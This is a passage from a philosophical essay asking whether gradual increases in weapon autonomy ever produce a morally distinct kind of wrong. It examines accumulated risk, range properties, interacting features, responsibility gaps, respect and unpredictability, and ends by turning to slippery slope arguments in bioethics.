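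Accumulation can also justify a limit on the total instead of a test for each step. But it doesn't by itself produce a new kind of wrong, because a thousand small pains are only more of the same thing. The quantity of pain makes a difference in kind because most people think the rule against torture is much stricter than the rule against causing discomfort. Applying the model to autonomy requires a similar reason why a large loss of human control falls under a different rule from a small one. Any resulting line would be blurred, just as torture doesn't begin at any particular turn of the switch.

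### Risks that add up

Quinn's self-torturer knows that his pain will increase, but with machines the concern is more often that something will eventually go wrong. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of making a grave error each time it makes a decision without supervision. The chance that it avoids a grave error in n decisions is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Decisions between human reviews | Chance of at least one grave error |
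|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose instead that one system in every thousand has a hidden fault that makes all its decisions wrong, and that the others never make mistakes. The chance of any error in 1,000 decisions is only 0.1%, but if there is one error, there are 1,000. The average is still one error per 1,000 decisions. Weapons with a learned classifier probably fall between these two cases, because every copy of the software has the same blind spots. For such weapons, assuming independence overstates the chance of any error and understates how many errors there will be if any occur.

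The risk seems to jump from row to row in the table because each row has ten times as many decisions as the one before. The first decision adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and the thousandth adds only 0.037. The curve is steepest at the start and has no tipping point, so an exact limit on the number of decisions depends on somebody choosing an exact percentage of acceptable risk. If they choose 5%, the system may make 51 decisions between reviews, and if they choose 50%, it may make 692.

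A more serious problem with using these figures to argue for frequent reviews is that if a human looks at each decision only after the system has acted on it, the chance of a grave error somewhere in 1,000 decisions is still 63%. The review helps only if it can undo the error or stop it from causing others. A user can restore a file that an office agent deleted, but nobody can reverse a missile strike on a school. For weapons, the argument therefore supports approval before each attack, or fewer attacks, much more strongly than inspection afterwards.

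Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a similar problem about smoking. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and standard decision theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. They think this is wrong, since a person can sensibly smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. They make the same point about leaving a child out of a car seat for one short trip. People care about the total risk as well as the risk of each choice. An army could likewise refuse to allow a thousand unsupervised attacks without thinking the thousandth is more dangerous than the first.

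This is a good reason for a different rule, which is one of the four meanings of "morally distinct", but it doesn't support the other three. The thousandth decision is the same sort of gamble as the first, so it involves no new wrong. Responsibility stays with whoever set the interval between reviews, since that person could have worked out the risk. And a machine doesn't become a moral agent by making more decisions.

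Some changes in quantity produce new behaviour. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts have properties that we can't work out just from the laws governing the parts, even though the parts still obey those laws. These properties are called emergent. For example, a single water molecule is neither liquid nor frozen. In theory, a change such as freezing is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so in a glass of water it is extremely steep but still smooth.

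The 63% in the table follows from the 0.1% by simple arithmetic, so it isn't emergent. Feedback between machines is a better example of emergence. Two automatic defence systems might face each other across a border, where each may mistake the other's fire for an attack. If every shot provokes an average of R shots in reply, one false alarm leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … shots in total, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is less than 1. The total is two shots when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, the average is limited only by the supply of ammunition. Making each system slightly more sensitive could therefore turn a brief mistake into a battle, although tests of either system alone might find nothing wrong.

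A threshold in behaviour still isn't a moral threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) illustrates this with freezing water and aircraft breaking the sound barrier. Natural laws explain why these changes happen where they do, but no such law fixes the point at which something begins to matter morally. In the border example, the moral reason for drawing a line at R = 1 is that uncontrolled battles kill people, and the mathematics only shows where such battles begin.

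Emergence might one day help support the claim that a machine has come to matter morally for its own sake. The same paper considers the idea that certain combinations of simpler capacities "click" together to produce a property that gives moral status. It finds this plausible for something as basic as consciousness but much less promising for rational agency. In either case, defenders would have to explain why those combinations produce the property and others don't.

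### Range properties

Philosophers have discussed thresholds most thoroughly in debates about human equality. People commonly say that humans matter more than other animals because humans can reason, plan and understand morality. But some humans do these things better than others, so the argument seems to imply that some humans matter more than others. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem, after the philosopher Peter Singer, who raised it.

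In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based equality on "moral personality", the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Everyone with at least a minimum of this capacity counts equally, however much more of it some people have. Rawls called this a range property, one that everything above some point on a scale has equally, as a point just within a circle's edge is as much inside the circle as its centre is. Jeremy Waldron, who has developed the idea, compares it to legal jurisdiction, since a town just inside a border is subject to the country's laws as fully as the capital is.

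Gradual gains in autonomy could add up to a difference in kind without any one step being large. "Attacks a target that no human picked" could be a range property, meaning that everything within the range has it equally, from a missile with slightly wide settings to a network that runs a whole battle. One rule could then apply to both systems, just as one legal code applies to two towns in the same state.

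Arneson objects that Rawls merely stipulates that differences above the threshold don't count, without giving a good reason. He has the same worry about the Kantian view that the capacity for rational agency gives all persons equal status. He compares it to a view on which being taller is better and people over six feet are first-class citizens. If height matters so much, someone seven feet tall should presumably rank above someone barely six. Arneson grants that the line could be thick, with a band of unclear cases in the middle, so that a tiny difference wouldn't have enormous consequences, but he still thinks its position is arbitrary.

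A property that doesn't come in degrees can still be too trivial to mark a moral difference. Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons are beings who have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Arneson replies by imagining two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly wishes to be rid of its desire to graze. The difference is clear, but too trivial to make one deer a person and the other an animal. A sharp line between machines could be trivial in the same way. For example, every weapon either has a confirmation button or doesn't, but the button doesn't protect anyone if operators press it without looking.

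In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) criticises his own theory. He had proposed a "threshold of respect", above which all wrongful killings are equally wrong, whatever the victim's abilities or remaining years of life. He lists seven challenges to it, most of which arise from basing an all-or-nothing status on capacities that come in degrees. For instance, children develop gradually, so it is implausible that each of us became everyone else's equal at a single moment. Breaking someone's leg is also worse than breaking their toe because it does more harm. A 20-year-old normally loses much more by dying than a 90-year-old does, yet under the theory the two killings are equally wrong.

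McMahan suggests adding a second threshold, with a group between the two. This helps with children, who would no longer have to go from one extreme to the other in a single step. But the theory would still have boundaries, and he remains sceptical that anyone can fully answer the challenges.

Defenders of equality have several replies to the complaint about differences above the threshold, which Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, calls the "variations objection". Christiano (2014) considers treating unequal rationality like unequal natural talent, as a reason for some kind of redistribution but not for different ranks. He presents this as one of two possible routes and doesn't claim to have fully justified it. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, accepts that people's underlying capacities differ but holds that their status should depend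 directly on the range property, not on those capacities. He connects this with "opacity respect", which means declining to measure how capable people are.

Carter's reply is attractive when applied to people, but it doesn't work for weapons. It would be insulting to measure citizens' rationality before deciding how much their interests count. Missiles can't be insulted, and a government would be negligent if it didn't measure their error rates. So Arneson's objection is stronger for machines, where differences beyond the threshold should count.

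Differences among systems past the threshold can matter without making the threshold useless. Those systems all share a range property, meaning they have it equally however far past the threshold they are, but that property doesn't have to determine every rule that applies to them. Every driver needs a licence, but lorry drivers have to meet further requirements. Similarly, a rule could require extra testing for every weapon that attacks targets no human picked, and set stricter limits on those that search for longer or over a larger area.

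*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* reaches a similar position about persons and animals. It argues that because the exact place of any threshold is arbitrary, crossing it should make only a moderate difference to moral status, and that large differences should depend on how far apart two beings are in capacity. It rejects, for example, a view that sets the threshold at 5 on a scale of capacity and gives a being at 4 a moral status of 4 but a being at 6 a status of 10. The paper argues for a smaller gap and accepts the uncomfortable result that if all persons are equal, including young children who are only just above the threshold, then persons can't rank far above dolphins, which are only just below it.

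This result is less troubling for machines, since hardly anyone holds that all autonomous weapons are equal. It would be sensible to impose a modest duty at the line and heavier duties further along, so the model supports a different rule for machines. The line can be sharp or thick, depending on which property people choose.

It could also support the claim that a machine has become a moral agent, if a machine ever acquired a sense of justice and a conception of its own good. But, as with the robots Sparrow imagines, the claim wouldn't depend on how far along the series the machine was.

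### Interaction between features

Many moral arguments compare two cases that differ in only one respect. The best known is James Rachels's story of two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

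Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argues that this kind of reasoning depends on the unstated assumption that each moral factor adds the same amount wherever it appears. If factors can affect one another, the difference between killing and letting die might matter in some cases even though it makes no difference in another. G. E. Moore had already warned in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples: tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone.

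People can make the same mistake about autonomy. For example, someone might point out that it wasn't wrong for email programs to start deleting spam without asking, and conclude that human review doesn't matter morally in weapons either. But the lack of review could be harmless in an email program and still be part of what makes a weapon wrong.

Consider three features: lethal force, no human check on the target before the system acts, and an open-ended choice of targets.

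| Lethal force | No check | Open-ended targets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A missile that an operator steers to a chosen tank, watching until it hits |
| No | Yes | No | A thermostat that controls one room |
| No | No | Yes | A camera that reports anything unusual to a guard |
| Yes | Yes | No | A cruise missile sent to a chosen bunker, which nobody checks again before it hits |
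| Yes | No | Yes | An armed drone that looks for enemy fighters and waits for approval to fire |
| No | Yes | Yes | A spam filter that deletes whatever looks suspicious |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An armed drone that attacks anyone it classifies as an enemy fighter |

Someone could reasonably think that only the last system involves a special wrong. If each feature contributes nothing by itself, addition can't produce this result, because three zeros add up to zero. Multiplication can, because if each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is 1 only in the last row.

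The same method works when the features come in degrees. Suppose an engineer raises all three together in steps of 0.1. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 increases their product by about 0.06, while going from 0.9 to 1 increases it by about 0.27, more than four times as much. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a change that made no moral difference early in the series could make a large one later.

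A defender of addition could answer that each feature is slightly bad morally, and that only the three together are bad enough to outweigh the military benefits. This would give the right result for every row, but it also implies that a thermostat nobody checks is slightly bad morally, which is hard to believe.

A cleverer defence treats the combination as a feature in its own right. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Someone with this view could say that the last drone has a further feature, letting a machine decide unchecked whom to kill, and add its badness to the total. This may save the general theory that value is additive, but it doesn't affect the argument about weapons, because both sides agree that the last drone has something bad about it that none of the other systems has.

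The more serious danger is that anyone who wants a line in a particular place can invent an interaction there. Defenders of this model, like those who think that moral status appears when certain capacities "click", need to explain why this combination matters and others don't. A plausible explanation for the three features is that each human safeguard makes up for the lack of the others. A commander who picks the bunker knows what the missile will hit. When the drone picks the target, a person who checks it can catch a mistake. If both safeguards are missing but the system can only delete emails, somebody can recover them. An armed drone with all three features has none of these protections.

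This explanation supports a special rule for such weapons. It also helps explain how responsibility can shift, since perhaps nobody involved knew who would die or could have prevented the deaths. But it is still about the risk of mistakes, so it doesn't establish a new kind of wrong. Doing so would require adding the dignity objection, which holds that people are owed some human consideration before they are killed. If that objection is right, the wrong depends on all three features, because it can't occur if the machine doesn't kill anyone or if a human has considered its victims.

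The resulting line doesn't follow the order of the series. An anti-personnel landmine has all three features, while a general agent that keeps a company's computers secure comes last in the series and normally lacks the first. The line would be sharp if each feature were simply present or absent, but checking comes in degrees. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack does only a little checking. People will also tend to blame whichever feature an engineer adds last. If a drone already chooses its own targets, removing the approval step seems to be what makes it wrong. If it already fires without approval at a fixed list of targets, the problem seems to be letting it go beyond the list.

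## Responsibility, reasons and respect as tests of a moral break

The dignity objection is one of several arguments that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, even if they never hit the wrong target. Others appeal to responsibility, acting for the right reasons, and unpredictability. Each depends on a property that critics think sets autonomous weapons apart, so it matters where in the series that property first appears. An argument would also rule out weapons that nearly everyone except pacifists accepts if artillery shells already have the property, and it applies to nothing anyone has built if only machines with minds of their own have it.

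### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, he had in mind machines that adapt to their surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft run by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine hasn't malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument goes like this:

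- An army may use a weapon only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
- The designers aren't responsible, because a machine that learns from experience can do things they neither predicted nor controlled.
- The commander isn't responsible, because the machine chooses its own targets and its orders don't determine what it does.
- The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
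- Therefore, an army may not use such a machine.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He thinks that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody answers for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He accepts that wars include accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to means of fighting that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

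The responsibility gap widens gradually as a machine becomes more autonomous, because the case for blaming the people behind it weakens. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control completely but too immature to answer for what they do. He places both in a region between simple tools and full moral agents that is "fuzzy at both the upper and lower ends".

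The start of this region is harder to locate in the series. In one passage, Sparrow distinguishes autonomous weapons from existing ones by their capacity to choose their own targets. That would put the start at step 5, where a missile can take any member of a class, or at the Harpy in step 7. But in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he says that some cruise missiles can already choose, to a limited extent, from a list of targets. Elsewhere in *Killer Robots* he has in mind future robots that can revise their own values, and he thinks existing weapons are well below this level. Neither a Harpy nor a munition with a learned classifier whose training ended before launch has values to revise. On this description, the gap doesn't begin until some version of step 10. This is the more plausible place for it, since anyone who launches a Harpy over a town is plainly responsible for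 what it hits, but it means the argument doesn't apply to any weapon in the first eight steps.

A related problem can arise even with a human in the loop. Sparrow imagines a fighter pilot who sees the surrounding aircraft as icons that an AI has labelled friendly or hostile. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because of a wrong label, a human made the final decision, but it isn't clear that the pilot deserves the blame.

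Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can close the responsibility gap, as Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate describes. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that there is no gap, because a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have known what would happen and could have acted differently. If nobody could have known, a death it causes is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is itself responsible, in proportion to its autonomy.

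This dilemma assumes a sharp division that the example of child soldiers puts in doubt. Robillard's phrase "in direct proportion" also seems to allow for partial agents. If a machine deserves a third of the blame for a massacre, but nobody can punish it and it can't feel guilt, then nobody really bears that third, which is close to what Sparrow means by a gap.

A better reply is that the humans' share of the blame doesn't shrink. Simpson and Müller accept that something like Sparrow's gap exists in ordinary life. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents couldn't have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had sent the boys to kill. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, armed them and sent them out to kill, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony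 and his lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Every weapon has someone who decided to use it, even if that person didn't choose whom it would attack, so a weapon is more like Kony's soldiers than like the boys in Britain.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar point with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other men from his platoon raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, and he shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders, Green had written on a psychological screening form that his only interest was killing Iraqis. His superiors left him on duty and so share the blame, though this does not reduce his own. Schieman thinks that a commander who sends out a machine unfit to kill discriminately is to blame in the same way. He worries that so many people could end up responsible for what machines do.

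Green's superiors had plenty of warning, whereas a commander whose machine has passed every test has none. Sparrow would say it is unfair to punish that commander for a massacre. This seems right if the charge is murder, but the commander can still be to blame for taking an unreasonable risk. If the risk was reasonable, the case looks more like Robillard's genuine accident.

Current law may not hold these people liable. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Programmers would usually escape liability too, because they might not have intended or foreseen the crime. But legislators could change these rules, and a gap in the law doesn't show that nobody is morally responsible. States can also compensate victims of wrongs that no commander ordered.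 *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) gives the example of the United States compensating the victims of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage.

Some deaths will still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses because its engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame, because strengthening the bridge against that would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere. Similarly, regulators might allow a robot that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants if engineers can't build a safer one, and nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

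Simpson and Müller set two conditions on this permission. The robot must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They don't think a lower total number of deaths is enough. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and those people could reasonably object.

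Blameless deaths can't be what makes autonomous weapons different, because they already occur at step 1, where a careful gunner can miss through no fault of their own.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument that would apply even if somebody were always responsible. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes its main example, a soldier who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees their suffering as a reason to hold back. He joins an army that is fighting a just war and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He obeys every rule about whom he may attack and how much force he may use, though only because he likes following orders. Purves and his colleagues expect readers to find it wrong to send such a man to war, and they argue that an autonomous weapon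 is like him:

- Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
- An autonomous weapon decides such matters.
- A machine can't act for moral reasons.
- Therefore, there is a moral objection to using autonomous weapons, however accurate they are.

They don't regard the objection as decisive in every case. A weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might still be justified.

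No machine in the series can act for moral reasons, from a shell to a network that runs a whole battle. Any break must therefore come from the premise about deciding. The gunner decides where to send a shell, so the gunner's reasons are the ones that count. If the missile in step 5 decides which member of its class to attack, the objection first applies at that step. If deciding requires weighing one consideration against another, the objection may not apply until step 9 or 10. The example of the sociopath doesn't help to choose between these answers, because he clearly makes decisions.

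Oddly, the objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary one, because only the first would decide whom to kill. Purves and his colleagues accept this, but add that sparing the children could outweigh the objection.

Dombrovszki replies that, by the same argument, self-driving cars would also be wrong. In an emergency, a car may have to swerve toward one person or another, and it can't make that choice for moral reasons either. Purves and his colleagues had foreseen this objection and answered that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars would seldom face such choices, while weapons would face them constantly. Dombrovszki objects that the difference in frequency is only one of degree, and that nobody has said how many lethal decisions a machine may make. As for purpose, Dombrovszki argues that an army in a just war may use autonomous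 weapons to protect civilians and end the fighting sooner.

These are fair points, but he also claims that only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison, because soldiers are legitimate targets. This misses the point of the example, in which the sociopath kills only legitimate targets and something still seems wrong.

Purves and his colleagues are willing to accept that perhaps no autonomous system, including a self-driving car, is good enough to make life-and-death decisions. This is consistent, but the argument then no longer applies only to weapons, and it becomes a moral objection to self-driving cars that would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

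Dombrovszki's other reply is that soldiers carry out their commanders' intentions, so it may be enough for the commanders' intentions to be good. If so, there was nothing wrong with sending the sociopath. Many readers will still feel that it was wrong, but they may have reasons that don't apply to machines. We may suspect that the man will stop obeying the rules when it suits him, even though the example rules this out. We may also think him callous for lacking a concern for others that every person should have, whereas a missile isn't callous for lacking it.

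### Respect for the person targeted

Sparrow later developed an argument from respect, which Jenkins and Purves (2016) summarise and criticise in *Robots and Respect*. The argument starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to an enemy should express an attitude to him as a person, not only to his situation.

- Even in war, people must treat those they kill as persons.
- This requires somebody to recognise what makes the person a legitimate target.
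- When an autonomous weapon picks its victim, nobody decides whether that person should live or die.
- Therefore, killing people with such a weapon fails to respect them.

Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, raised similar concerns about dignity in a 2013 report. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) sets out the legal version, which is that human dignity requires that only humans make the decision to take a human life.

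Soldiers recognize the people they kill to different degrees. A sniper may watch one man for an hour, while a mortar crew fires at a place on a map without seeing anyone. If respect required somebody to consider each victim, the unguided shell in step 1 would already fail the test. Jenkins and Purves conclude that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory". They add that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, sending autonomous weapons that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect.

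Leveringhaus explains why an autonomous weapon is so similar to a mortar. The person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers makes a general decision to kill them, and the machine then selects one soldier over another. With a mortar, chance determines which soldier dies. In both cases, the soldier dies because he was an enemy combatant who happened to be there. Humans also don't always give much thought to the people they kill. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had received and flew home without seeing whom they had hit.

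A critic could answer that a classifier, unlike chance, judges people, because it sorts them into those it will kill and those it will spare. This would exempt the shell and put the break at step 8, or wherever weapons begin to sort people. But the critic would have to explain why being sorted, well or badly, is worse than not being sorted at all, given that a weapon that sorts people can spare a child who happens to be nearby and a shell can't.

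Sparrow concedes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know who will die, and that this doesn't rule out respect. He therefore appeals to shared understandings of what respect requires. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though it causes the dead no pain. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks most people already see it in sending a robot to kill. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his reply to Jenkins and Purves, he explains that he doesn't rely on the danger to civilians because almost any weapon can be safe for them somewhere, even an anti-personnel mine in a marked and fenced field.

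This answers the comparison with artillery, because people may see contempt in a robot but not in a shell, even if the two are alike in every other way. But the moral break would depend on attitudes that may change as the weapons become familiar. Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. Dean (2022) argues that governments can respect such attitudes without a comprehensive ban.

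Leveringhaus offers a more modest argument. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a legitimate target, perhaps out of pity. Once an autonomous weapon has been deployed, nobody can refuse in this way. One way to measure this loss is by the time between the last human decision and the death, which is short for a shell, can be hours for a Harpy and may be years for a landmine. The loss therefore begins at step 1 and grows without any obvious break. Leveringhaus thinks it makes autonomous weapons harder to justify, but that saving enough lives could justify them.

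### Unpredictability

When Sparrow returned to the subject in 2016, he made unpredictability part of his definition of an autonomous weapon. Even when such a weapon is working perfectly, he wrote, some uncertainty remains about which people or objects it will attack and why. Leveringhaus considers unpredictability the most serious problem with these weapons, and his argument has three steps:

- It is reckless to release a weapon among civilians without being able to foresee what it will attack.
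- Autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable.
- Therefore, it is usually reckless to use them where civilians may be present.

He gives the example of an armed robot that learns to treat all children as threats because one child threw a rock at it. He also accepts that launching an autonomous weapon somewhere extremely remote might not be reckless, so he objects to most uses of these weapons, not to the weapons themselves.

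Unpredictability comes in degrees, but it doesn't rise steadily along the series. Sparrow pointed out in *Killer Robots* that we normally think of smart bombs as a more reliable way to hit the enemy than dumb ones. The guided weapons in steps 2 to 4 are more predictable than the shell in step 1, and the trend reverses only when humans stop choosing particular targets.

Uncertainty about whom a weapon will attack also begins earlier than uncertainty about why. The gunner often doesn't know who will be standing where the shell lands, and a Harpy's target is unknown at launch even though its rule is fixed. Step 8 is the first at which the reason for an attack may be unclear, because nobody may be able to state the rule that a learned classifier follows. Sparrow's condition requires both kinds of uncertainty, so it excludes the Phalanx and the Harpy and puts a break between steps 7 and 8. The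 break is fairly clear but not perfectly sharp, because engineers understand some classifiers better than others.

This break may not matter morally. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often they cause harm. Simpson and Müller discuss mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is too dangerous, but the rate across all patients might. If an army knew how often a classifier made mistakes, it could decide whether the risk was reasonable without knowing the reason for each mistake.

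This comparison is flawed because malaria patients don't try to defeat the trial. Enemies disguise themselves and change their tactics, so an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in battle. People can work out what a weapon would do in new conditions if they know its rule, but not if they know only its past error rate. This is a good reason to test learned systems more strictly and limit where armies use them. It doesn't make using them a new kind of wrong, since firing a badly tested shell is also reckless.

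Human soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus replies that machines are unlikely to do any better with present technology, and that a fully armed system can do more damage than any one soldier. His judgement about technology dates from 2022 and may become outdated. The point about damage is sound, but it applies equally to a bomber with a human pilot.

### The parity objection

Opponents can answer all four arguments with the parity objection. If a weapon that we rightly accept also has the property that is supposed to make autonomous weapons wrong, then that property can't be enough to make a weapon wrong. Unlike the sorites argument, this objection needs only one comparison, not a long series of small steps, so theories of vagueness don't answer it.

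Amoroso and Tamburrini describe two modes of the British Brimstone missile. In the first, a human marks the target with a laser. In the second, humans set the area, and the missile searches it for armoured vehicles and attacks them by itself. Nobody has individually picked the crews of those vehicles, and the missile can't respect them. If a machine's choice of victim always made an attack wrong, switching from the first mode to the second would be enough to make an attack wrong, even with only enemy tanks in the area. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, likewise rejects the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. The critics' claim covers every such decision, so one acceptable attack would refute it.

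The objection shows only that a property isn't enough by itself to make something wrong. Lack of respect, for example, might still contribute to a wrong when combined with other features, such as an open-ended choice of targets. Critics can defend their original claim in three main ways.

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept that their arguments also condemn some existing weapons. Sparrow does this with anti-personnel mines, which many countries agreed to ban in 1997. Leveringhaus suggests that the argument about refusing to fire should make us more worried about many established weapons. As with the sorites argument, a comparison can be used to argue in either direction, and someone who is sure that autonomous weapons are wrong may conclude that Brimstone's search mode is wrong too. This is reasonable for weapons that people already had doubts about, but much less attractive for artillery,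 because condemning every weapon that kills people nobody has considered individually comes close to pacifism.

Some critics will instead look for a threshold, which would make the property a range property, but the candidates lie far apart. The ability to choose a target begins at step 5, reasons that nobody can state begin at step 8, and values of the machine's own begin, if at all, beyond most versions of step 10. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a "formidable problem" to find a non-arbitrary point between Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets, and a machine with the skills of an infantryman. A threshold also needs a moral reason behind it. There is one for step 8, because the mistakes of a weapon are harder to foresee when nobody knows the rule it follows. But this is a reason for caution and does not show that the weapon is wrong in itself.

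The remaining reply is that less autonomous weapons involve the same wrong to a lesser degree. A mortar crew shows its victims a little less respect than a sniper does, and the loss is small enough for military need to outweigh it. The loss might be too large when a machine hunts people for days. This reply fits the arguments about responsibility, unpredictability and the chance to refuse, since all three come in degrees. It doesn't fit the right-reasons argument well, because a shell is as unable to act for moral reasons as a network is. The reply also gives up part of the original claim, because if the same reason applies throughout the series and only gets stronger, the most autonomous weapons may be gravely wrong but don't differ in kind from the others.

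### Machines as moral agents

A machine could also differ in kind by becoming responsible for its own actions, or by mattering morally for its own sake. Sparrow connects the two through punishment. He thinks we can sensibly blame something only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. In his view, breaking a robot or locking it up would count as punishment only if its suffering could move us to sympathy, and if we would feel we had done it a serious wrong on later finding it innocent.

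*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, defends the claim that future military robots could be morally responsible, but holds that whether this gives us reason to punish them depends on why we punish people. According to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, moral autonomy requires the ability to choose the principles and goals that guide one's life. Near-future weapons will get their goals from us, so they can malfunction or make mistakes but can't commit war crimes. Simpson and Müller also suggest that a system's ability to decide on its own ends is what matters.

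The general agent in step 10 doesn't meet this condition because a human still sets its aim, although it works out its own intermediate goals. A later machine might meet the condition gradually, much as children become responsible. It could begin by choosing among aims that its users listed, then learn to adjust an aim based on experience, and eventually be able to abandon one.

Suffering is a harder case because, although pain can be mild or severe, it is difficult to imagine a being halfway between feeling something and feeling nothing. If there is no halfway state, one small engineering change in a long series could produce the first machine that feels, and its makers might not notice which machine it was.

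A being can also meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A dog can suffer but isn't morally responsible for biting someone. A machine might respond to moral reasons without feeling anything, though some philosophers hold that understanding such reasons requires consciousness.

Robillard points out that if a weapon ever became a moral agent, it might be seriously wrong to switch it off, reprogram it or make it fight our wars. Sparrow adds that an army that built such machines to avoid losing soldiers would defeat its own purpose, because it should mourn the machines' deaths as it does those of human soldiers.

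## Slippery slope arguments in bioethics

People who use the sorites argument claim that accepting one system commits us to accepting the next. Many opponents of autonomous weapons worry, more practically, that accepting modest systems now will lead people to build terrible ones later. Either view can become a slippery slope argument, in which someone opposes a first step, A, because it leads to something clearly bad, B.

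Bioethicists have analysed slippery slope arguments in great detail because many of the changes they study are gradual. Embryos develop and illnesses worsen over time, and legislators often open a new medical practice to a small group of patients before considering others. Researchers can also check some of these arguments' predictions, since several countries have allowed euthanasia for decades.

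The modern debate began in 1957, when the Cambridge legal scholar Glanville Williams proposed legalising euthanasia and wrote that only religious opinion could condemn it. Yale Kamisar, an American law professor, replied a year later with non-religious objections. He predicted that vulnerable people would come under pressure to die and that doctors would eventually kill patients who couldn't consent. As Jones recounts in *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?*, these predictions couldn't be tested in any major jurisdiction until 1984, when the Netherlands began to tolerate voluntary euthanasia.

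### Logical and empirical slopes

A *logical slope* is an argument that accepting A leaves no good reason to reject B. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg distinguishes two forms. In one, A and B don't differ in any morally relevant way, so anyone who accepts A must accept B. The other is a sorites argument, which connects A to B by a chain of tiny steps.

John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia has the no-difference form. A doctor who ends a patient's life on request must first judge that the patient would be better off dead. If death can benefit a patient who asks for it, it can also benefit one who cannot ask. Keown concludes that anyone who accepts voluntary euthanasia must also accept killing some patients who haven't consented.

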